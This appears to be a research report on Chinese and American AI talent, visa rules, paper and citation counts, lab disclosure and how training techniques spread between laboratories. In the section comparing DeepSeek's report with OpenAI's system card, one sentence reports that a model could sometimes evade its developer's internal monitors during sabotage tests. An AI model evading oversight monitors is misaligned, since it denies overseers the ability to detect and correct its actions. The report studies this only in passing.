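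The 70.3% in the DeepSeek study therefore does not measure how many Chinese researchers return to China. The figure is surprisingly far below 100%, given that these people wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou. Former staff and incorrect name matches probably explain most of the remaining 29.7%.

Zegart and Johnston concluded that American institutions serve as "steppingstones" for researchers who then take their skills to China. This fairly describes DeepSeek's returnees but not Chinese AI researchers in America generally, at least in the 2019 group, of whom about one in ten took that step. Zegart and Johnston's point about domestic training holds up much better, because Sheehan and Zhuang's sample leaves out people who never went abroad. America has kept most of the Chinese researchers it attracted, and China has built strong laboratories largely with researchers who never went to America.

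### Founders and senior returnees

Some returnees can matter far more than others, but a return rate counts them all equally. Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Only three of the 87 who stayed in America founded companies there. These numbers are very small, but a difference would make sense, since people often go home because they want to start a company.

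Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, is one of the ten. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, which he finished in 2019 after four years instead of the usual six or so. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have had postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, later recalled that Yang turned all this down because he "would regret it for the rest of his life" if he didn't at least try to start a company, a reason unrelated to visas. Yang founded Moonshot in 2023, and three years later its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world.

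These careers are limited evidence of how much returnees matter, because newspapers profile the ones who succeed and nobody has compared them with the ones whose companies failed. If Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh, many of Moonshot's engineers would have gone to Alibaba or ByteDance and done some of the same work there. DeepSeek became China's most famous laboratory under a founder with no American training. Returnees have helped China, but it is hard to argue that they were essential to its reaching its present position.

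A returnee's knowledge also depends on when they left. Someone who went home in 2019 took excellent training and good contacts, but no knowledge of how OpenAI would build ChatGPT. A researcher who leaves an American frontier laboratory today knows which expensive experiments failed, and that could save a Chinese rival months. A few such people might speed up China's progress more than hundreds of returning students would, and neither career study was designed to identify them.

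The United States benefits from senior Chinese researchers at least as much. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's superintelligence laboratory in June 2025, the company named eleven new researchers. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported from an internal memo that all eleven were immigrants and seven came from China.

### China's trouble recruiting foreigners

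China has had little success attracting researchers who did not grow up there. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a two-year campaign that included a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, but cites Carnegie China's 2025 ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to every American-origin researcher in China.

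This ratio does not count people who moved in 2025 or Chinese researchers who went home, and it excludes returnees such as Yang Zhilin. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents it as one researcher making "the reverse move from the United States to China", which can be misread as either count.

Carnegie China's sample contained roughly 1,500 researchers in the United States with first degrees from Chinese universities, so the ratio implies about 50 researchers in China with first degrees from American universities. Some of those 50 are probably Chinese citizens who studied in the United States and later returned home, so the number of Americans could be very small.

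For now this is a modest handicap, because China produces so many researchers itself. It matters more for overtaking the United States than for keeping up. Chinese laboratories choose almost entirely from people who grew up in China, and even a country that large will not have the best person for every job. American laboratories can hire that person from India, France or China.

### American visa rules

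In July 2026 the United States limited student visas to four years, and Beijing hinted at retaliation (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*). An American doctorate in computer science usually takes longer than that, so a student who starts one must now expect to ask for more time partway through, with no guarantee of getting it. This gives Chinese students choosing between Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua another reason to stay in China. The effect will take years to show up in researcher headcounts, because the students deterred in 2026 would have published most of their work between about 2028 and 2032.

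The other policy concerns the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B petitions. A federal judge struck the fee down in June 2026, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 through ordinary rule-making, open for public comment until 24 September (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). Trump meanwhile extended the original order to September 2027, although the courts were still blocking it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

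The only measured effect of the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is on workers other than AI researchers. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*. These firms bring in many programmers at modest salaries, so the fee wipes out their profit. A frontier laboratory that wants a particular researcher can pay it. The fee is more likely to hurt young companies with little money and new graduates who have not yet shown that they are worth an extra $100,000. Several years of legal uncertainty may also deter people, whatever the courts decide.

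Cuts to American research budgets also push people out, mainly from universities. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that thousands of Chinese researchers across all fields are leaving because of uncertain funding, American suspicion and bigger budgets in China. The Princeton sociologist Yu Xie told CNN that Chinese universities regard the American changes as "a gift from Trump". AI is better protected than most fields because companies pay for so much of the research. Nearly half of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang found still in America had company jobs, which don't depend on federal grants, while the forty professors are more exposed to cuts.

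### Chinese recruitment and exit limits

China's recruiters have concentrated on Chinese people overseas. ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all ran stands at NeurIPS to find potential returnees, according to KrASIA. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told the same reporter that about 70% of the AI researchers they knew stayed in the United States and 30% went back. The 30% is only one person's impression, but it is well above the one in ten in the 2019 group and is consistent with younger researchers being more willing to leave.

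Nobody can say how well the official programmes work. China has no public database of foreign or returning scientists, according to The Star's *TOP SCIENTISTS ARE CHOOSING CHINA*. Its reporters went through announcements from universities and the scientists themselves, and found at least 20 prominent scientists and engineers who had moved to China in the previous year. Some of them would have moved without a grant, and a count of arrivals leaves out everyone who turned down an offer.

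China has also begun to stop some people from leaving. In the best-known case, regulators barred the two co-founders of Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, from going abroad while investigating Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company. By May 2026, the founders were seeking about $1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back, according to the news report *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*. The report also described wider limits on travel by AI specialists.

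Exit limits keep a few valuable people and their knowledge in China, but they could also hurt its recruitment. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider that the move may be permanent, and a foreigner has even less reason to take the risk. If the limits spread from founders involved in a disputed sale to ordinary laboratory staff, they could deter more people from returning than they stop from leaving. There are no figures yet on either effect.

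In March 2026 the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to boycott NeurIPS because the conference had barred submissions from organisations under American sanctions, such as Huawei (ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026)). A fall in China's share of authors at the 2026 conference could therefore reflect this dispute rather than researchers leaving.

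### Did visa rules keep Chinese researchers at home?

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in America has fallen by more than half since 2019. American visa rules may have kept them out, or China may have become a better place to work. The News International reported that Damien Ma of Carnegie China blamed both and called China's industry "formidable".

The share of researchers who went to neither country is a rough test of whether American restrictions were the main cause. If they were, that share should have grown, because students who wanted to go abroad but couldn't get into the United States could have tried Britain, Canada or Singapore. On the same headcounts, it was about 7% in 2019, 5% in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Researchers who would once have gone to America seem to have stayed in China.

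That suggests China is drawing them, but doesn't prove it. Some students may have wanted to go only to America, with China as their second choice, and the samples for 2019 and 2022 are small. All three dates also come before the four-year limit on student visas, and the H-1B fee was only a few months old when the 2025 conference was held. But if Chinese jobs and universities are the main attraction, looser American visa rules would win back only some of these researchers, and China's domestic workforce would keep growing with or without them.

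## Counting papers and citations, and what laboratories withhold

A large research workforce speeds up progress only if other people can use what it produces. The usual check is to count papers and citations. China leads the United States on both, but the figures have large gaps, the biggest being the research that American companies never publish.

### China's share of AI papers and citations

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications from 2024. It used OpenAlex, the same catalogue used in the study of DeepSeek's authors.

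| | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI papers | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| | 2022 | 34 | 58 |
| | 2023 | 34 | 50 |
| | 2024 | 41 | 46 |

OpenAlex had no country for 39% of the 2024 papers, so the shares in the first row are too low for both countries. Among papers with a known country, China produced about 29% and the United States 12%. The missing data probably didn't create China's lead, because the United States would have to lead by 27 percentage points among the unidentified papers to draw level. But the trend is unreliable, because the American share fell by three points in the same year that the number of papers without a country jumped.

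Most of these papers have little to do with frontier models. Stanford HAI classed only about 34,000 of them as being about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

The yearly list of the 100 most cited papers is a better guide to important work. America's lead on it shrank from 31 papers in 2021 to five in 2024, mostly because the American total fell. China may already be ahead if Hong Kong is counted as part of it. Stanford HAI credits a paper to every country with an author on it and lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. The headcounts of NeurIPS authors include Hong Kong in China. Counted that way, China would lead if at least six of the 15 had no mainland co-author. Papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations, so the ranking could still change.

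Citations are a crude measure because each one counts the same, whether an author cited a paper because its method was essential, because it supplied a test, or because a reviewer would expect to see it.

China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States received 12%. But of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, 52% went to American patents and 30% to Chinese ones. American patents are older on average and have had longer to collect citations, so the difference in usefulness is smaller than these shares suggest.

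### Do Chinese researchers mostly cite each other?

In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, and 202 million citations to them. They found that 57.2% of the citations to Chinese articles came from China, while 37.1% of the citations to American articles came from the United States.

Big countries will have high figures even if nobody plays favourites, because they write so many of the papers that do the citing. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtracted what a country's size would predict:

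home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

Their results imply that China wrote 14.9% of the papers and the United States 21.2%. China's home bias is therefore 57.2 − 14.9, or 42.3 points, and America's is 15.9. Iran and India have the next largest biases after China, at 23.2 points each. China's bias was 28.5 points in 2000 and rose steadily after that. With controls for distance, language and field, China's bias was at least seven times that of the average country, although the average includes many very small countries.

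Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the level its size would predict. For China, each home citation counts for about a quarter of a foreign one, which cuts its total from 16.9 million to roughly 9.8 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, found nearly the opposite. Chinese papers' bias toward citing papers from their own country was low compared with other major countries and had been falling for about fifteen years. To measure it, they shuffled the citations in a network of about 45 million papers from all sciences at random ten times, keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations the same. They then divided China's actual rate of home citation by the rate in the shuffled networks.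 The ratio was above one, so some bias exists. All three authors work at Chinese institutions and had public Chinese funding, which is a reason to look closely at the method but not to dismiss it.

The two teams can both calculate correctly and still disagree about the trend, because one subtracts and the other divides. Suppose a country writes 5% of the world's papers and supplies 20% of the citations to its own papers. Years later it writes 25% and supplies 55%. The difference has doubled from 15 percentage points to 30, while the ratio has fallen from 4 to 2.2.

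This doesn't explain why they disagree about whether China is unusual. Qiu and colleagues' figures would give China a ratio of 3.8 and America a ratio of 1.75. Timing is probably part of the reason. Most Chinese papers are recent, so the papers citing them come from years when China wrote a large share of all papers. A benchmark based on China's average share since 2000 is too low for those years. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by matching publication dates.

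Neither study isolates AI. Computer science is one of Qiu and colleagues' 20 fields, and China has the largest home bias there too. But they counted citations only to journal articles, whereas AI researchers prefer to publish at conferences, and their data stop a year before ChatGPT. Subtracting their 42 points from China's share of AI citations would therefore be a mistake.

If Chinese laboratories learn from each other's papers, they will cite each other often, so discounting home citations, as a ranking of national prestige might, would discard evidence of that learning. Some home citations do seem to be made out of courtesy, though. Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on the same topic as the paper they cited.

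Across the sciences, Chinese researchers use American work more than Americans use theirs. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that China's tendency to cite American research far exceeded the American tendency to cite Chinese research, which was close to zero. Qiu and her co-authors reported in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022) that Chinese chemistry articles received half as many American citations in the raw data as chemistry articles from other countries. If American AI researchers also use Chinese work less, China's openness has helped American laboratories less than it could have.

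### Use by foreign laboratories

The use of Chinese methods abroad is a check on citation counts, because home bias can't inflate it. An engineer in California doesn't need to impress a Chinese grant committee and will use a Chinese method only if it works.

Some companies' citations suggest such use. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from the American chipmaker AMD, cites DeepSeek's reports on V2, V3 and V4. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from SK Telecom of South Korea, cites reports on the GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek models. But a citation doesn't prove that a company borrowed anything. AMD also cites Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably for comparison.

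Looking for adoption abroad is also biased, because it misses borrowing that companies don't disclose. If OpenAI trained its next model with a DeepSeek technique and published no details, nobody outside the company would know.

### What DeepSeek and OpenAI disclose

DeepSeek and OpenAI released major models less than six months apart, DeepSeek with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and OpenAI with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares the report with the card's section on data and training.

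| | DeepSeek on V4-Pro | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, with the settings for attention | Nothing |
| Training method | Learning rates, batch sizes, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the order of the stages | Reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers |
| Data | 33 trillion tokens, in broad categories such as code, maths and web pages | "Diverse datasets", filtered partly to reduce personal information |
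| Computing power | No total in the pre-training chapter, but enough detail for an estimate | Nothing |
| Failures | Repeated instability, a remedy that did not last and two that worked | Nothing |

DeepSeek's account of the instability is probably the most useful part for a rival. The model's error would suddenly spike during training. Restarting from an earlier saved version helped for a while, but the spikes came back. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the "experts", sections of the network, only a few of which process any one token. The mechanism that chooses the experts seemed to make the problem worse.

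One remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older copy of the weights. This added about 20% to the running time while it was on, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a spike. The other was to cap the extreme values, a technique DeepSeek credits to OpenAI. DeepSeek admits it doesn't fully understand why either works. A laboratory that reads this before starting a similar run could save weeks of expensive chip time.

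Readers can also estimate how much computation V4-Pro's pre-training took. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10²⁵ operations. Readers can't make the same estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said at launch that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, but the number of chips is little help without the length of the run.

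OpenAI discloses more about its training data than DeepSeek in some respects, because European law requires it to. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports using "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest range on the form. It also names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source and says that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training material. DeepSeek names no sources in its section on pre-training data. Neither company discloses enough for anyone to rebuild its dataset.

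A system card has a different purpose from a technical report. OpenAI reports at length on safety tests, including the finding that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to attempt sabotage. DeepSeek's report has no safety chapter. But knowing how a model behaves in tests doesn't help anyone build one, so a competitor learns much more from DeepSeek's report than from OpenAI's system card.

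DeepSeek is also more open than many Chinese developers. In 2025, 80 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI classed as notable came without their training code. Thirty of the 95 were Chinese and only 15 of the 95 included the code, so at least half of the Chinese models lacked it.

### Research that American companies keep private

OpenAI has withheld details of its methods since at least March 2023, when it left the model's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, giving competition and safety as its reasons. Google DeepMind was long the most academic of the big laboratories, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. According to Stanford HAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclose the size, data or training time of their largest models.

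The citation figures are consistent with this. The number of industry papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, while companies were building more than 90% of notable models. But the fall overstates how far companies have pulled back from publishing. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the six can't include every paper with a company author. Some of the drop may mean that companies now publish more with universities.

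Counting public papers therefore overstates China's share of all research, perhaps by a lot. Suppose three American laboratories each make 50 discoveries and publish ten of them, while three Chinese laboratories each make 30 and publish 25, with no discovery made twice. China would have made 90 of the 240 discoveries (38%) but 75 of the 105 published ones (71%).

Each Chinese laboratory knows the 105 published discoveries and five secrets of its own, 110 in all. Each American laboratory knows the same 105 and 40 secrets of its own, 145 in all. The American laboratories are still ahead, but they don't benefit from one another's secrets, and most of the published discoveries are Chinese.

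If the Chinese laboratories had published nothing, each of them would know 60 discoveries and each American laboratory would know 70. Chinese openness has added 50 discoveries to what each Chinese laboratory knows and 75 to what each American one knows, so in this version it widens the gap. This result depends on the assumption that no laboratory repeats another's work. If each American laboratory had already privately made more than 25 of the 75 published Chinese discoveries, the Chinese laboratories would gain more from Chinese openness than the American ones.

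American laboratories have far more chips to run experiments on, so their unpublished work seems likely to overlap a good deal with what Chinese laboratories publish. Outsiders can't measure the overlap because they can't see the unpublished work. Counts of papers show that a growing share of the research other people can build on is Chinese, but they can't settle whether openness favours China.

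### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

Open research also depends on shared publication venues, which can quickly close to some researchers. On 23 March 2026 the California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS released a handbook requiring submissions to comply with American sanctions. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers dozens of Chinese organisations. The companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

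The law may not have required this. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury clarified in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing of work by sanctioned parties were allowed, though rewriting or co-authoring it might not be.

Two days later, the China Computer Federation called for a boycott of both submitting to the conference and reviewing for it. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, then joined in. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as Tang reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

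CAST also stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and said it would not count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when assessing researchers for future funding, according to Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to help run peer review.

The organisers apologised on 27 March, four days after the handbook came out, and blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, as The Transmitter reported in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). They withdrew the wider restriction, but Wired could not determine whether CAST would reverse its own measures.

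A lasting split would hurt university researchers most, because they rely on conferences for feedback, contacts and recognition that helps them win grants. The companies building China's best models depend much less on conferences, because they publish their technical reports directly online.

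## Tracing techniques from one laboratory to the next

Chinese laboratories' technical reports list the methods behind each model, so a reader can check whether one laboratory's discoveries reach the others and how long that takes. Five methods account for much of what the leading open models have in common. DeepSeek published four of them. The fifth, Muon, is American, but Moonshot was the first to describe using it on a model with a trillion parameters.

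### Storing less of the text

A language model uses all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. For each earlier token it needs a key, which is used to determine how relevant that token is now, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. Each layer of the model does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. Recomputing the keys and values for every new token would be slow, so the model stores them. For long texts they take up so much memory that they limit how many users a chip can serve.

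DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would have to store

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 values per token per layer.

DeepSeek's alternative is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced with V2 in May 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model multiplies each token's internal representation by a matrix that compresses it into 512 numbers, then stores those instead of the full keys and values. Other matrices expand the 512 numbers into keys and values for all the heads. The model also stores one 64-number key, shared by all the heads, that carries the token's position in the text. That makes 576 stored values, 57 times fewer than the full keys and values. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per value, the stored values for a text of 128,000 tokens take up 9 gigabytes instead of 512.

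The 57-fold saving is relative to a method that few large models still used in 2024. Most had switched to grouped-query attention, a method Google researchers published in 2023 in which several heads share one key and value. With eight shared key-value pairs of the same size, a model stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, 3.6 times as many as with MLA. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's methods, sharing among too many heads also reduces accuracy, a loss that MLA avoids.

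### Grading answers against each other

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better attempts at a task more likely, so it needs a standard for "better". The usual method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second model to predict how well each attempt should score. This second model is often as big as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

DeepSeek dropped it in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), published in February 2024 with a model for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

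advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

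Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere came close to the same idea, also in February 2024. They recommended dropping the second model and instead comparing each answer with the average of the others, a technique from 2019.

### More and smaller experts

Researchers at Google did much of the early work on mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router chooses a few of the network's experts for each token. In January 2024 DeepSeek proposed splitting the experts into smaller pieces and using more of them at a time. With 16 experts and two active, the router can choose from 120 pairs. Splitting each expert into four and activating eight of the resulting 64 requires the same computation but allows 4.4 billion combinations, so each expert can specialise more narrowly. DeepSeek also added shared experts that process every token, so that the others need not all learn the same basics.

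The American company Databricks released a model with a milder version of this design two months later. Databricks probably had the idea independently, because it would have chosen the design before training the model.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task. DeepSeek-V3 instead gives each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, the program slightly lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones.

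### A better way to adjust the weights

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the standard optimiser, sets the size of the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in December 2024, works on a whole table of weights at once. A typical update to that table is large in a few directions and very small in the rest. Muon makes the update equally large in every direction, which seems to help the model learn from rarer patterns.

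In February 2025 Moonshot reported that, in tests on a series of small models, Muon with some adjustments needed only about half the computation of AdamW. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters. Muon caused problems on bigger models, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). In a trial with 53 billion parameters, some attention scores quickly passed 1,000, which can ruin a training run.

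To fix this, Moonshot checked the largest score in each head after every step. If it exceeded 100, the program shrank the weights that produce that head's queries and keys. For a score of 250, it multiplied both sets of weights by the square root of 100/250, or about 0.63, which brought the score back to 100. With this addition, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error.

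### Skipping most of the text

MLA shrinks what a model stores for each token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, released with V3.2-Exp in September 2025, adds a small "indexer" that uses little compute to score the earlier tokens and selects the 2,048 highest-scoring ones for the compute-heavy part of attention. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of them. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) reports that this more than halved the cost of training and serving the model on long texts.

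The general idea predates DeepSeek's work. In 2020, researchers at Google and the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, built models that attended to only part of a text, mostly in fixed patterns. DeepSeek contributed a trainable method for choosing that part with little computation, and evidence that the method works in a leading model.

### How quickly the methods spread

Most dates below for attention designs come from Ding and from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba survey of 59 model releases. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) compared the optimisers and routers of recent open models.

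| Method | First published | Later users, with the delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | DeepSeek, January 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen1.5-MoE (2), Kimi K2 (18) |
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math (7), ByteDance (13), Allen Institute for AI (13) |
| MLA | DeepSeek, May 2024 | MiniCPM3 (4), Kimi K2 (14), Meituan's LongCat-Flash (16), GLM-5 (21) |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, December 2024 | Moonlight (2), Kimi K2 (7), GLM-4.5 (7), DeepSeek-V4 (16) |
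| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, September 2025 | GLM-5 (5), Tencent's Hy4 (11), Kimi K3.1 Pro (13) |

The median delay before adoption is about a year. The sample includes only some adopters, but the delay hardly fits the idea that a success "soon" reaches everybody. A laboratory can usually change its architecture only when it trains a new model from scratch, which may happen once a year. American companies can also read a technique's paper during that year. Small trials come sooner. Moonlight, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* announcement describes as similar in architecture to DeepSeek-V3, appeared two months after V3.

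Chinese laboratories adopt techniques from one another. Moonshot took MLA from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek later switched to the optimiser that Moonshot had shown could train a trillion-parameter model. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and then, in June 2026, reduced the computation it needed. In GLM-5.2, one indexer serves four layers instead of one (*Multi-layer Indexer*, 2026). Tencent's Hy4 also reused indexes across layers in August, as did DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September. DeepSeek may have reached this independently, but it could also have read about it, since researchers had published on the technique in March.

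Laboratories also reject some methods. Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of the main Chinese laboratories in 2026. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, an interview with Shao, he said that they test DeepSeek's innovations and find that some do not improve their own models. Some found the methods in V4 more complicated than necessary. If the other laboratories were all building on DeepSeek, Lambert argued, they would take its model and do only the later training stages themselves. Instead, they spend heavily on their own pretraining.

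Tan and colleagues likewise found that attention designs were becoming more varied. None of the releases they recorded from 2022 and 2023 mixed different types of attention, compared with 17 of the 27 from 2026. So publication gives each laboratory more components to choose from when it designs its own model.

Sharing techniques can spread mistakes too. Ding noticed that open models had begun to fall further behind closed ones around mid-2026, after many of them adopted sparse attention, and suspected a connection. The supporting proof uses a task in which a model must combine information from across a text to work out which item to look up. A two-layer model with full attention always gets this right, but a sparse model with few layers can do barely better than guessing.

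But Ding also proved that more layers solve the problem. If each layer selects 2,048 tokens, three layers are enough for a list of a million items, because 2,048 × 2,048 is more than four million. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Kimi K3, which didn't use sparse attention, also trailed the American leaders. The proof is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese laboratories have made a shared mistake, though they do risk making one when so many of them learn from the same few papers.

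### From DeepSeek-V3 to the Kimi and GLM models

The Kimi models are the clearest example of what a laboratory can gain from a rival's paper. Moonshot AI compared K2 with V3 line by line in its report, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the figures for K3.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
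| Parameters active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 93 |
| Type of attention | MLA | MLA | 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, 24 of MLA |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 96 |
| Experts | 256 | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 16 |

K2 is recognisably a modified V3. Moonshot kept the number of layers, the form of attention, and the arrangement of one shared expert and eight chosen ones, and changed other settings where its own experiments gave it a reason to. In small trials, V3's ratio of 8 experts chosen from 256 needed 1.15 times as much computation as 8 from 384 to reach the same error. Doubling the number of attention heads from 64 to 128 would have reduced the error by about 1% at most, but processing a text of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83% more computation. Moonshot chose 64 because it was building a model for agents, which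 read long texts constantly.

Other parts of K2 were new. Besides its additions to Muon, Moonshot used a language model to reword good source texts. In a test, an early version of K2 correctly answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions after training on the same texts ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten reworded versions. Moonshot also generated large numbers of practice tasks that required the model to use software tools.

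DeepSeek's published cost for V3, $5.6 million at rental prices, leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. A lab that starts from the finished design avoids some of those costs. Moonshot could use its chips to adjust a design that already worked, which is probably the clearest saving from openness in this record.

Moonshot then kept K2's main network for some time. K2.5 added an image component to it, according to Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*. K2.6, released in April 2026, still had about a trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026).

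K3 was a bigger departure. Three quarters of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a store that grows with the text. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) traces the method through four stages:

1. Linear attention adds each new token to the summary. Over a long text, old and new information blur together.
2. DeltaNet first looks up what the summary already holds under the new token's key, and corrects only the difference.
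3. Gated DeltaNet also lets the whole summary fade at a rate the model controls.
4. KDA gives each part of the summary its own rate of fading.

Moonshot developed only the last of these techniques. Research groups in Switzerland did much of the work on the first two, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Nvidia developed the third. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* describes K3's architecture as "self-developed", which is fair to the engineering but leaves out where most of the techniques came from.

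The remaining quarter of K3's layers use DeepSeek's MLA. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released files that each of these layers still stores 512 numbers per token, but without the extra 64 for position. According to SemiAnalysis, KDA keeps track of word order instead. K3's 24 MLA layers therefore store 24 × 512 = 12,288 numbers per token, about a third of V3's 35,136, although K3 is four times the size of V3.

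K3 also compresses tokens before sending them to the experts, a technique Nvidia had introduced with its Nemotron 3 models. Its attention residuals, a newer technique, let each layer draw directly on the output of any earlier block of layers, whereas a normal model passes along only a running total of earlier outputs. SemiAnalysis estimated that attention residuals make computing 1.25 times as efficient.

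Z.ai took even more from its rivals for its GLM models. GLM-4, from June 2024, used grouped-query attention throughout. By February 2026, GLM-5 used DeepSeek's MLA and sparse attention and was trained with Muon. In August, GLM-5.3-Flash combined 34 layers of Moonshot's KDA with 11 of DeepSeek's sparse attention, ten months after Moonshot first published KDA. Moonshot did not make the same combination until October, in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai was therefore the first to combine the two companies' techniques, as advocates of openness predict.

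### Ideas cross borders in both directions

Chinese laboratories have gained at least as much from foreign research as from each other's. The models discussed above are all transformers, the design that Google researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek's first language models closely followed Meta's Llama. OpenAI showed the first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model, four months later. Gated DeltaNet was introduced in an American paper. Alibaba began using it nine months later, and many recent Qwen models use it for three quarters of their layers.

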